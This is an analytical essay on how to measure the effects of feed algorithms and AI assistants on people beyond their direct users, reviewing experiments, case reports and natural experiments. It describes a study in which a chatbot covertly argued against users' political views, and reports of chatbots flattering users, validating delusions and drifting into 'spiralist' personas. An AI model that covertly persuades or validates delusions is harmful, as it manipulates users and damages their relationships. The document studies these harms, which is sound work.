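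Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain hysteresis by imagining a test of a language app in which long-time users stop using it for a week. The users would remain just as fluent, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. This is a serious objection to treating the deactivation study as a measure of Facebook's effects over the previous decade. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers on the Meta project, accepts a version of this objection. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the results don't rule out that social media created polarization in the past.

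But people who stop using a language app would stay just as fluent if it had never taught them anything. Hysteresis, the persistence of an effect after its cause is removed, makes a null result less informative, but does not make it evidence of harm. Some effects also reverse quickly, as issue polarization did within weeks in the 2018 deactivation experiment. And hysteresis is not an objection when the question is what would happen if a regulator switched the algorithm off tomorrow. An experiment that removes the algorithm is the right way to answer that question, at least for direct effects.

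Feedback can make short experiments misleading in either direction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of smokers who quit for two weeks, become irritable and gain weight, so that a short trial would suggest cigarettes are good for them. In the sleep-reminder campaign, the platform's response outlasted the change that triggered it, but the effect faded from 13.8% in the campaign week to 3.6% eight weeks later. If more viewing had led the recommender to serve more compelling videos, and those had led to still more viewing, the effect should have grown.

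As evidence of spillover, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the voting message on Facebook, whose estimated effect through friends was several times its direct effect. They also say interference biased the Meta experiments towards zero. This is slightly misleading, because so few people took part that the treated users could hardly have affected the control group. The estimates are sound for changing one person's feed, but changing everyone's could have a larger or smaller effect.

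### Interactions that dampen an effect

Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede that negative feedback can shrink or reverse an effect, but they expect underestimates to be more common. The feed experiments contain several examples of negative feedback. Participants who saw fewer like-minded posts engaged more readily with those that remained. People who left Facebook spent more time on other social apps. If everyone left, the same people would be on those apps, perhaps having the same arguments.

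Companies and political opponents can also push back against a harm. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* describes how Facebook eventually stopped favouring political posts that attracted comments and reshares, after its own studies found that removing some incentives for engagement reduced reports of bullying and views of misinformation. Harm to a few thousand trial participants is unlikely to provoke such a response, but harm to a whole country might. Likewise, if a feed made a whole population more conservative, liberal campaigners would presumably work harder to win people back, but nobody would notice a shift among the 580 people who switched on X's algorithm.

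A large multiplier also requires people to respond strongly to their friends' attitudes. In the model used earlier for cluster experiments, friends could make the effect on society ten times the direct effect only if people adopted 90% of any change in their friends' average attitude, and twenty times only if they adopted 95%. If people instead reacted against half of the change, the effect on society would be a third smaller than the direct effect. None of the feed experiments measured which response is closer to the truth. Other factors, such as longer exposure, could account for part of Cunningham's multiplier, but each would need its own evidence.

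An auditor who finds an effect of 0.03 on individuals therefore can't report 0.03 as the effect on society, and can't report 0.3 or 0.6 just because people influence one another. The difference between the individual and societal effects depends on how people respond to changes in those around them, which can only be measured by an experiment that changes many connected people at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend such experiments, and point to an ongoing study of teenagers' mental health that assigns groups instead of individuals.

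## Tracing the effects of AI assistants on people around the user

The provider of an AI assistant usually sees only the user's conversations with the assistant, whereas Facebook can see who a user's friends are and what they post. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her sister has treated her unfairly. She may then phone her sister, message her on another company's app or stop speaking to her, and the provider won't see any of this. If the sister uses the same assistant, the provider probably can't tell that the two accounts belong to relatives.

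Without a map of contacts, a provider can't group connected users into clusters, as Facebook and Kuaishou do, or survey people whose names it doesn't have. It also can't always tell from a conversation who said what. Chen and colleagues point out that chat software typically files all human input under a single "user" role, so the words of someone else in the room can look like the user's own.

Most researchers have therefore studied one link at a time, either from the assistant to the user or from the user to someone else.

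### How much an assistant changes its user

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot that argues for one side. These experiments measure the effect of such conversations, but not how often they happen in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) set out to measure both in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

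The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, people in one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

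| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero and is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. It is so small partly because the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income, which came up in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers gave everyone an economics news story and some suggested topics to discuss. Even then, 40% of the group never heard about basic income from the chatbot.

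The rarity of covert arguments explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on people who heard one was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

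The comparison also favours the open conversation because its survey came straight afterwards. In a side experiment on the same platform, a chatbot that spoke well of social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, still six times the covert effect.

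This is good evidence that a company would struggle to shift opinion on a topic of its choosing just by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. It is less reassuring about harms that start with something the user brings up, because a flattering assistant can agree with whatever grievance its user mentions, while the covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise its topic. Velez and colleagues also measured only the participants' own views, not those of their friends or families.

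### What users pass on

A change in users' attitudes poorly predicts what they will say or do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second study, how much people said they had learned predicted the change in their attitudes (a correlation of 0.85) but not the change in behaviour such as signing petitions (−0.16). An auditor therefore can't use an attitude survey to estimate how much users will pass on to other people.

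There is better evidence that assistants affect how people speak. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", in 824,634 podcast episodes that sounded unscripted. They compared each word's popularity with that of a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44% higher than its control predicted (22% to 63%).

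The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 3% noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

So an assistant can change what its users say even when they aren't using it, and other people will hear them. Yakura and colleagues show only in a simulation that those people then pick up the words, and the podcasts suggest that people can also react against them. By early 2026, after "delve" had become known as a sign of AI writing, it appeared 35% less often in a general sample of podcasts than predicted from its control.

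In an experiment by Song and colleagues, 83 people talked with a chatbot and then with a human partner. They expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges with the partner if the chatbot had always supported them, 39% if it had given both sides and 31% if it had always opposed them. Only the difference between 49% and 31% was statistically significant, and even that result is doubtful because the test treated 502 exchanges as independent, although each participant contributed about six.

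The human partner was a research assistant who argued from a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards consensus. The script made the conversations comparable, but it also prevented the experiment from showing whether participants changed anyone else's mind. If the result is real, it partly counts against the fear that flattering chatbots make people quarrelsome. The opposing chatbot may also have had a benefit, since 59% of its users changed their stance after talking to it, compared with 31% of those who had heard both sides.

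### Suggested messages in a group

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), the people on both sides of a conversation could respond freely. Across 80 online sessions, 711 people discussed a divisive political topic in groups of three or four. Each session had four three-minute rounds, and after each round people could move to another group or start a new one.

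In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages that firmly defended the participant's own opinion. In others, its suggestions also took account of the rest of the group's opinions and looked for common ground. A third set had no AI. The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which would be 1 if everyone talked only to people who agreed with them.

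Suggestions aimed at finding common ground reduced this correlation by 0.135 over the session, a significant improvement on the sessions without AI. Only 6% of participants changed their stance, so the benefit came from people staying among others with more mixed views. The one-sided suggestions had no significant effect on the correlation, but they pushed the groups' average opinions further apart. The model that wrote them was told to reinforce the participant's stance even if it was divisive, so an ordinary writing assistant might do less harm.

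Because Huq and colleagues randomized whole sessions, their estimates include whatever participants passed on to one another. The effect also seems not to have depended on a person's own use of the AI. About a quarter of the people who were offered the common-ground suggestions never sent one, and how much someone used the suggestions did not predict how mixed their company became. But people chose how much to use them, so this comparison doesn't cleanly estimate spillover. Offering the suggestions to a random half of the people in some sessions would give a clean estimate.

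Simply telling participants to acknowledge others and look for common ground had no detectable effect. That comparison is weaker than the others because those sessions took place the following year and were not randomized alongside the rest. The experiment also covered only 12 minutes of discussion among strangers, who could leave a group without consequences, which is much harder to do in a family.

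### Patients who share a doctor

The most direct test of whether an assistant affects people who don't use it comes from a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues randomly divided 179 doctors there into an exposed group of 117 and an unexposed group of 62 (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026). Among patients who booked online with an exposed doctor, a random half received a link to a medical chatbot before their visit. Patients of unexposed doctors never received one.

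As in other two-stage experiments, comparing patients of the same exposed doctor who did and didn't get the link gives the direct effect of offering the chatbot. Comparing patients without the link between exposed and unexposed doctors gives the spillover.

The chatbot usually attached warnings to what it said about medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of the replies that mentioned them. Patients who received the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%. The chatbot therefore influenced doctors who hadn't used it, mainly those who said they were open to patients' input.

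The influence does not seem to have spread further. When patients did not have the chatbot, exposed and unexposed doctors treated them alike, and any difference between the two groups disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. Doctors apparently responded to each patient without changing their general habits.

However, the doctors saw few chatbot users. Patients were offered the chatbot for 5,828 visits but used it before only 998 of them, which is eight or nine visits per exposed doctor over the month. Since about a third of the hospital's patients walk in without booking online, chatbot users made up about 6% of an exposed doctor's patients.

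By a rough calculation, the study could easily have missed a spillover. About a third of an exposed doctor's patients received the link, so a 4.6-point fall among them is a fall of about 1.5 points across all the doctor's patients. If doctors had carried half of that average change over to patients without the chatbot, prescriptions to those patients would have fallen by about 0.8 points. The comparison has a standard error of about 0.6 points from chance alone, and differences between doctors would probably make it larger. The researchers rightly limit their conclusion to the level of use in their experiment.

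The design is still a good model for an auditor, because it measures outcomes for people who had no access to the assistant and uses medical records instead of chat logs. It could work wherever many people deal with the same professional. In schools, for example, an auditor could give an assistant to half the pupils in some classes and to no pupils in others, then compare the pupils without it across the two groups of classes. A larger share of pupils would have to use the assistant than of patients in the hospital study.

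### What reports of delusions can show

Researchers can't ethically try to give people delusions, so the evidence on that harm comes mostly from cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through its website. The people affected wrote 95 of them, and relatives or partners wrote most of the other 90. Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 reports described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

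Reports like these can alert doctors and companies to a harm that nobody is measuring. They can't show how common it is, because they come only from people who believed a chatbot had done harm and who found the form. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users. If 2 in 10,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, about 180,000 of those users would do so even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would discuss their delusions with it. But most people harmed by a chatbot will never have heard of the form, so the true number of cases could be far above 185.

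The reports don't establish cause either. About a third of the people affected already had a psychiatric diagnosis. The most common reason for using the chatbot was companionship, which someone who is becoming ill and losing friends may seek from a chatbot. The chatbot may also have made the illness worse, but nobody can tell how often without a comparison group. Morrin and colleagues say that their data show neither prevalence nor causality.

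What gets reported also depends on who fills in the form. First-hand and second-hand accounts differed by 54 percentage points in how often they mentioned isolation. Relatives may notice things the affected person does not, or may write only about the worst cases.

Some of the harm falls on other people. A third of the reports described the breakdown of a relationship, and five described harm to others. If a husband leaves his wife because he thinks his chatbot is conscious, the harm has spread to her even if she never shares his belief. The researchers recorded the users' beliefs but not whether anyone around them came to share them. Isolation, which appears in more than half of the reports, might keep a delusion from spreading, since an isolated person has fewer people to tell.

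### Did spiralism spread between people?

Some users hold such similar beliefs that they seem to have picked them up from one another. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published by Adele Lopez in 2025, describes this pattern after a look through hundreds of Reddit accounts. The account owners typically believed that they had awakened a conscious being inside a chatbot. They posted long mystical texts, largely written by the chatbot, about spirals, recursion and AI rights. Lopez called this loose belief system spiralism.

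There are signs of person-to-person spread. Users published prompts called "seeds", meant to bring out the same kind of character in other people's chatbots, and set up forums to share them. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed. Lopez tried several seeds, and about half produced a similar character.

But the timing suggests a common cause. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April. Most cases began with one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had updated on 27 March. If that model tended to drift towards the same mystical themes in long conversations, its users could have reached similar beliefs separately. Searching for accounts by these themes will also turn up ones that look alike. Lopez was unsure how far the users shared an ideology rather than being "thematically convergent".

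The posts may also have had few readers. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) summarizes reporting by *The Verge* that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. That makes it hard to attribute most of the cases to the posts, although someone can copy a prompt without leaving a comment.

The most likely explanation is that the model started most of the early cases and shared prompts added some later ones, but Lopez's account can't show how many. *Persona Parasitology* notes that comparisons with parasites have so far been mostly descriptive, and asks what they would predict. One prediction is that people who have seen one of the shared prompts should be more likely to develop the belief than similar people who haven't. To test this, an auditor would need to know when each person first saw spiralist material and when their own chatbot started to produce it. Cases that began without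 such exposure would suggest that the model started them.

The beliefs could also spread through the models themselves. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how ideas that one user develops with a chatbot might circulate in a community and then enter the text that later models learn from. Lopez found that many spiralist texts were explicitly meant to do this. A later model could then pass the ideas to someone with no social connection to the first user. This is plausible, but neither source measures whether it has happened.

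### The "cognitive virus"

*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people move between not using language models, using them and depending on them persistently. In this model, existing users draw in new ones, some users stop, and dependence reinforces itself as it becomes common. Past a critical threshold, a small rise in use can push the whole population into dependence and cause a sharp loss of cognitive skill.

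The model shows that such a tipping point is possible if use spreads from person to person. The researchers assume it does, "because people learn from other people" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Say LLMs Appear to Be Acting as a Cognitive Virus*). The assumption is reasonable, but a growing number of users isn't enough to confirm it.

Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 use an assistant, and 50 more start this month. If existing users recruited them, the 150 users will recruit about 71 people next month, slightly fewer per user because fewer non-users remain. If an advertising campaign brought them in, and each non-user is as likely to respond as before, about 47 people will start next month. Accelerating growth can still come from either contagion or advertising, because a campaign whose reach increased by half would also bring in 71 people and produce the same totals for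 the town.

In this argument too, use of the assistant spreads from person to person, and the harm comes from each person's own use. For example, a student might start using a chatbot because his friends do, then forget how to write an essay because he uses it. To find the effect of withdrawing the assistant from one group of students, an auditor needs to measure both the loss of skill and the spread of use.

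Use of a harmful assistant may also spread more slowly, because its users are less willing to recommend it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot covertly argued with them were more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it to a friend.

### Multiplying the links

An effect on users can fade quickly or keep growing as it passes to others, depending on a few numbers. Suppose a million people use a chatbot that covertly argues for a policy, and 1% of them change their minds, the best estimate from the covert-persuasion experiment. The table starts with those 10,000 people and shows the results under two sets of invented assumptions.

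| | Weak chain | Strong chain |
|---|---|---|
| Users who change their minds | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who bring it up with others | 20% | 50% |
| People each of them tells | 2 | 10 |
| Share of listeners convinced | 5% | 30% |
| Others convinced at the first step | 200 | 15,000 |
| Others convinced at the second step | 4 | 22,500 |

In the weak chain, each convinced person convinces 0.2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.02 others, so the effect almost vanishes after one step. In the strong chain, each convinces 0.5 × 10 × 0.3 = 1.5 others, so the belief keeps spreading until few people are left to convince. The number of people convinced at the start doesn't determine whether the belief keeps spreading. If one open conversation with each user changed 210,000 minds instead of 10,000, the weak chain would convince 4,200 others at the first step and then die out just as fast.

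In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to argue for policies in text conversations with strangers. Ordinary people moved their partners' views by 4.7 points out of 100, and AI moved views 8.2 points further than that. So a user who repeats a chatbot's argument will probably be less convincing than the chatbot was.

Between 24% and 34% of partners who had opposed the policy supported it after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. The 30% in the strong chain therefore looks possible, but it is probably too high for everyday life, because the persuaders in the experiment were trying to win, some were elite debaters, and some partners might have changed their minds anyway. Friends may trust one another more than strangers do, but their conversations also move on to other topics.

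The two rows about who speaks up and how many people they tell have the least evidence. Costello and colleagues asked whether participants would post about a conspiracy theory after a chatbot had argued for it, but few studies track users' later conversations with people they know. Errors in these numbers also multiply. If each of the three assumptions in the weak chain were three times too low, each convinced person would convince 0.54 others instead of 0.02, which is 27 times as many.

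Even accurate averages can give the wrong number of listeners. Suppose half of users talk to 20 people each and the other half talk to nobody, so the average is 10. If the chatbot convinces only the talkative half, multiplying the number of convinced users by 10 gives half the true number of listeners. If it convinces only the quiet half, the same calculation still predicts listeners, although nobody else hears the argument.

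An auditor can avoid the multiplication by measuring the assistant's effect on the people who live with its users directly, in one experiment. The auditor would recruit couples or housemates, randomly assign one member of each pair to a version of the assistant, and survey the other. If a version moved its users by 0.36 standard deviations and their partners or housemates adopted a quarter of that change, they would move by 0.09. About 3,900 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting this effect. If they adopted only a twentieth of the change, the auditor would need about 97,000 pairs.

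## What auditors outside the company can measure

An auditor can run trials with couples and housemates without a company's permission, but these measure only effects within a household. To estimate the effect on a whole community without the company's help, an auditor usually needs a natural experiment, in which some communities' access to a system changes for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If everyone in a town gets a product in the same month, comparing that town with towns that don't yet have it measures the effect on users plus any effect they pass on to their neighbours.

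### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages. Students needed a college email address to join, and by September 2005 about 85% of those at colleges with access had a profile. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the arrival dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey. The survey didn't record who used Facebook, so they compared colleges that had it with colleges that didn't have it yet.

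Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose an index of poor mental health rises from 0.10 to 0.25 at colleges that receive Facebook, and from 0 to 0.07 at colleges that don't. The rises are 0.15 and 0.07, so the estimated effect is 0.08. The regression version is:

index = college effect + survey-date effect + β × (1 if Facebook has arrived) + student characteristics + noise

The college effect removes lasting differences between colleges, and the survey-date effect removes nationwide changes. Braghieri and colleagues estimated β at 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.033), equivalent to a rise from 25% to 27% in the share of students with depression.

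This estimate includes students who never joined Facebook but whose friends did. It can't show how much of the harm reached them, although they are unlikely to account for most of it. If the 15% without accounts had suffered all the harm, the effect on each would have been 0.085/0.15, or 0.57 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. The effect on severe depression was 0.07, close to the 0.09 found on a similar question in the 2018 deactivation experiment, which paid individuals to leave. Large spillovers would probably have made the effect on a whole college bigger. But the studies were 14 years apart, with different people and a very different Facebook, so the comparison is only weak evidence against large spillovers.

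The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at colleges that got it earlier and those that got it later. Facebook went to selective colleges first, and their students already reported worse mental health. Suppose depression rose by a tenth everywhere for reasons unrelated to Facebook, from 30% to 33% at selective colleges and from 20% to 22% at the others. The calculation would then wrongly attribute a 1-percentage-point rise to Facebook.

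Eckles (2023) points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends* that the first colleges to get Facebook differed from the last by about as much as the estimated effect. To protect colleges' privacy, the survey's owner disclosed only the semester when Facebook arrived, so the study compares just four groups of colleges. The result is statistically significant only if the analysis includes both the first group, with universities like Harvard, and the last, with many community colleges. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040).

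Eckles accepts that the estimates of 0.059 and 0.085 are too imprecise to tell apart. Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had Facebook the longest, so leaving that group out would lower the estimate if the harm grows with time. They also compared students at the same college whose length of exposure differed because they had enrolled in different years. That comparison doesn't require colleges to follow parallel trends, and it also suggested that harm grew with exposure.

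The study is moderately good evidence that Facebook's arrival harmed students' mental health, but the size of the harm is uncertain. It provides little evidence about ranking algorithms, because Facebook had no feed of posts when it first reached the colleges.

### Facebook outages and attacks on refugees

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the flames of hate*, found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook was high, attacks on refugees were more common in German municipalities with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar ones with light use. This could have happened without Facebook's influence if people in the heavy-use municipalities reacted more strongly to the same news.

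Müller and Schwarz therefore used major Facebook and internet outages. An outage cuts people off from social media but leaves the events in the news unchanged. In outline, the comparison is:

attacks = β × sentiment × use + δ × sentiment × use × outage + town and date effects + noise

β measures how much more closely attacks follow online sentiment in heavy-use towns, and δ measures how an outage changes this. If δ equals −β, the link disappears during outages. The abstract of a 2019 draft, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* by Müller and Schwarz, says that outages "fully undo" the correlation. The published abstract leaves that phrase out, though it still treats the outages as evidence of cause.

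The design assumes that an outage affects attacks only by interrupting social media. A storm that cuts a town's internet might also keep would-be attackers at home, and an internet failure could delay reports of an attack. Failures at Facebook avoid the problem of local storms but are rare. If the heavy-use towns would normally have had two extra attacks, on average, during all the outages combined, there would be a 14% chance of seeing none even if the outages made no difference.

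An outage cuts off Facebook for everyone in a town at once, so the comparison includes the influence that users have on one another and on people without accounts. But the comparison would miss any effect that persists during the outage (hysteresis). An outage also removes private messages, groups and the feed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### The same designs for AI

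Each of these designs has a counterpart for AI systems.

| Event | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Places that have the assistant and places still waiting | The company chooses where to launch first |
| Outage | Heavy-use and light-use places, during the outage and at other times | It ends before slow harms can change |
| National ban | The country and its neighbours, before and after | There is only one treated country, and some users get around the ban |
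| Update for everyone | Heavy-use and light-use places, before and after | Heavy-use places may be changing for other reasons |

Italy's data protection authority caused ChatGPT to go offline there for about four weeks in April 2023. That might be long enough to affect how students write their homework, but it is probably too short to change a friendship. The effects of any other event in Italy that month would also look like effects of the ban.

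When a product is released in stages, the standard regression can mislead an auditor because it also compares places just getting the product with places that already have it. Suppose harm at a college rises by 0.05 in each of the first two semesters with the product, and a second college gets it one semester after the first. Harm then rises by 0.05 at both colleges that semester, so the difference between them is zero. Braghieri and colleagues avoided this problem by also using newer methods that compare new adopters only with places that don't have the product yet. Those methods showed the harm growing over time, while the standard regression showed it staying roughly flat.

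Natural experiments created by age limits are poorly suited to measuring spread. In October 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. An auditor could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, but many of them are classmates, so effects that spread between them would tend to reach both groups and cancel out of the comparison. Comparing schools where many pupils had used the app with schools where few had would capture more of these effects.

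### When everyone gets the update on the same day

If a company updates an assistant for all its users at once and an auditor doesn't know who uses it most, the only comparison left is with the past. An interrupted time series extends the earlier trend and checks whether the data depart from it after the event:

score = a + b × day + c × (1 after the release) + d × days since the release

Here c is an immediate jump and d is a change in the daily trend.

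*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, the model many members were attached to. Before the release, the words in members' posts were becoming slightly more pleasant, by 0.00017 a day on a scale from 0 to 1. The score changed only slightly right after the release, but then fell by 0.00033 a day. At that rate, it would be 0.03 below the old trend after 60 days.

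The release clearly changed what people talked about, because posts reacting to model changes rose sharply straight away, and a sudden jump on the day of a release has few other explanations. It is much less clear that the release caused the slow decline in mood, since anything that happened in the following months could have affected that trend. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI soon announced that it would bring GPT-4o back for paying users, so some members lost it only briefly. In October, OpenAI promised a new version with a personality more like GPT-4o's.

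The way Lee and colleagues collected the posts could also have produced a decline. Reddit's interface returned at most 1,000 posts per query, so they combined the forum's highest-rated posts with its newest ones and added more from the same users. The older posts in the sample were therefore more likely than the newer ones to have been chosen for their popularity. If popular posts are more cheerful, the sample would grow gloomier over time even if the forum didn't.

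Shorter windows leave less time for other events to interfere. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compares Reddit users' perceptions of chatbots before and after several releases. For GPT-5, the changes within about nine days correlated at 0.78 with those over the full period. This suggests that the pattern appeared early, though other news in the same week could have contributed to it.

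Even if the release caused the whole decline, the forum data couldn't show whether members influenced one another, because they had all lost the same model on the same day.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger version of the design. The study pooled 19 occasions when companies changed or withdrew an AI companion, using about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. It also used posts from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to predict what would have happened without the changes. An unrelated event is unlikely to coincide with all 19 changes, and a national crisis should affect the other forums too.

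After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% (95% interval 0.3% to 20.6%). The odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5%, but the interval just includes zero (−1.2% to 25.3%). These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical update, because the researchers included most kinds of change only if users had visibly complained. The classifiers may also have mistaken talk about a deleted companion's "death" for signs that the writer was in crisis. Comparison with the other forums also doesn't correct for news that mainly upsets people with AI companions.

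This result matters for any trial that gives a person's contacts a safer assistant, because losing a familiar version may upset those contacts and they may pass that distress on, even if the new version does less harm in the long run. In the study by Do and colleagues, stress rose by 5.8% at first and then fell by about 0.4% a day. At that rate, it would have returned to its earlier trend in about two weeks. The rate is uncertain, but an auditor should measure outcomes both soon after the switch and well after it.

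A better comparison group for GPT-5 would be people whose companions run on other companies' models. But Lee and colleagues found that ChatGPT users responded to unwelcome changes by moving their companions to rival services, so their complaints could reach the comparison group too.

### Experiments without the company's permission

Outsiders can also randomize what people see. The browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues used on X reorders a feed after the platform has sent it, so the platform doesn't have to agree. An auditor could ask whole friendship groups or school classes to install a similar extension, then randomly assign each group to one version of the feed. Getting enough of each group to join would be difficult. Extensions also don't normally change what people see in a phone app, so someone with a reordered feed on a laptop may still see the ordinary one on their phone.

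Auditors can pay people to change a platform's own settings, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X, and this also works on phones. In the EU, the largest platforms must offer at least one recommender option that isn't based on profiling, so an auditor there could pay some classes to switch to it and compare them with other classes.

Open platforms give researchers more control. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders can build feeds, apps and moderation services for Bluesky, a social network where users choose which ones to use. Researchers have tested modified apps meant to reduce emotional manipulation, and alternative feeds during major political events. Bluesky also makes public who follows whom, so an auditor could divide its users into clusters and invite everyone in half of the clusters to try a calmer feed.

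Most people would ignore the invitation. In the model used earlier for cluster experiments, a new feed changes anger by 2 points if everyone has it. If only 20% of each invited cluster accept, and the clusters are closed, average anger changes by 0.4 points. Dividing 0.4 by 0.2 recovers the 2 points if the effect is proportional to the share who accept and those people are typical. But the auditor needs about 25 times as many clusters to detect an effect one-fifth as large. Bluesky's users may also differ from people on larger platforms.

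To study assistants, a researcher can build a chatbot on a company's model through its developer interface, as Velez and colleagues did, and give different versions to different schools so that connected people get the same version. But pupils may also keep using their usual chatbot, and the researcher's version may lack features that affect harm, such as a long memory of past conversations.

### Individual reports as a warning system

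An auditor can't design an experiment for a harm that nobody has thought of. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting reports about a specific AI system from anyone it affects, and acting when many reports describe the same problem. They base the proposal on the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, which helped reveal that some people developed heart inflammation after Covid vaccines. They know of no public system like this in mainstream use for AI.

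OpenAI learned informally of problems with GPT-4o in April 2025, when users complained online that an update flattered them and endorsed conspiracy theories. The company withdrew the update within days. Dai and colleagues point out that social media is best at exposing problems that are funny or shocking enough to go viral. Complaints about a chatbot that slowly turns one spouse against the other may never spread widely.

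Reports can come from users' families, so they can cover harm to people who have never opened the app. The support group behind the reports of delusions that Morrin and colleagues analysed already hears from relatives. To be useful for studying spread, a report form should record whether the person harmed used the assistant, which people they know used it, and when each person changed.

Drug safety researchers often compare the share of each drug's reports that describe a given complaint, because they don't know how many people are affected. Suppose that 60 of 2,000 reports about a new model describe a relative adopting the user's false belief, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about older models. The shares are 3% and 1%, so this complaint is three times as common among reports about the new model. That is a good reason to investigate, but a single news story about such families could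 produce the same ratio.

Public posts can also give early warning. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a large Reddit forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or becoming attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method would have detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before news coverage of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

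This method tracks what people think is worth posting, which can differ from what they do. Posts about programming became less common on the forum as ChatGPT grew, probably because using it for code had become ordinary. The people who post there also aren't typical users. The researchers make no formal causal claim.

### What European law lets outsiders see

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Article 40 lets researchers obtain public data, such as posts, to study risks to society. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. Vetted researchers can also request internal data through a national regulator to study risks that include serious harm to people's mental well-being.

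The Commission's detailed rules for internal data took effect in October 2025. They list users' networks, the content each person saw and A/B test results as examples of what researchers may request. These data could be very useful for studying contagion, because when a company assigns users to versions at random, it also randomizes how many of each user's friends get the new version. A researcher with the assignment records, the network and a suitable outcome could estimate spillovers from a test the company ran for other reasons. The company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

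Designated companies must also pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission's rules allow auditors to use experiments, but the audit's purpose is to check whether the company has complied with the Act. The Commission itself can demand access to a company's data and algorithms. None of these provisions expressly lets a researcher, an auditor or the Commission order a company to randomly assign users to different versions. A company under investigation could offer to run such an experiment, and the Commission could then make that commitment binding.

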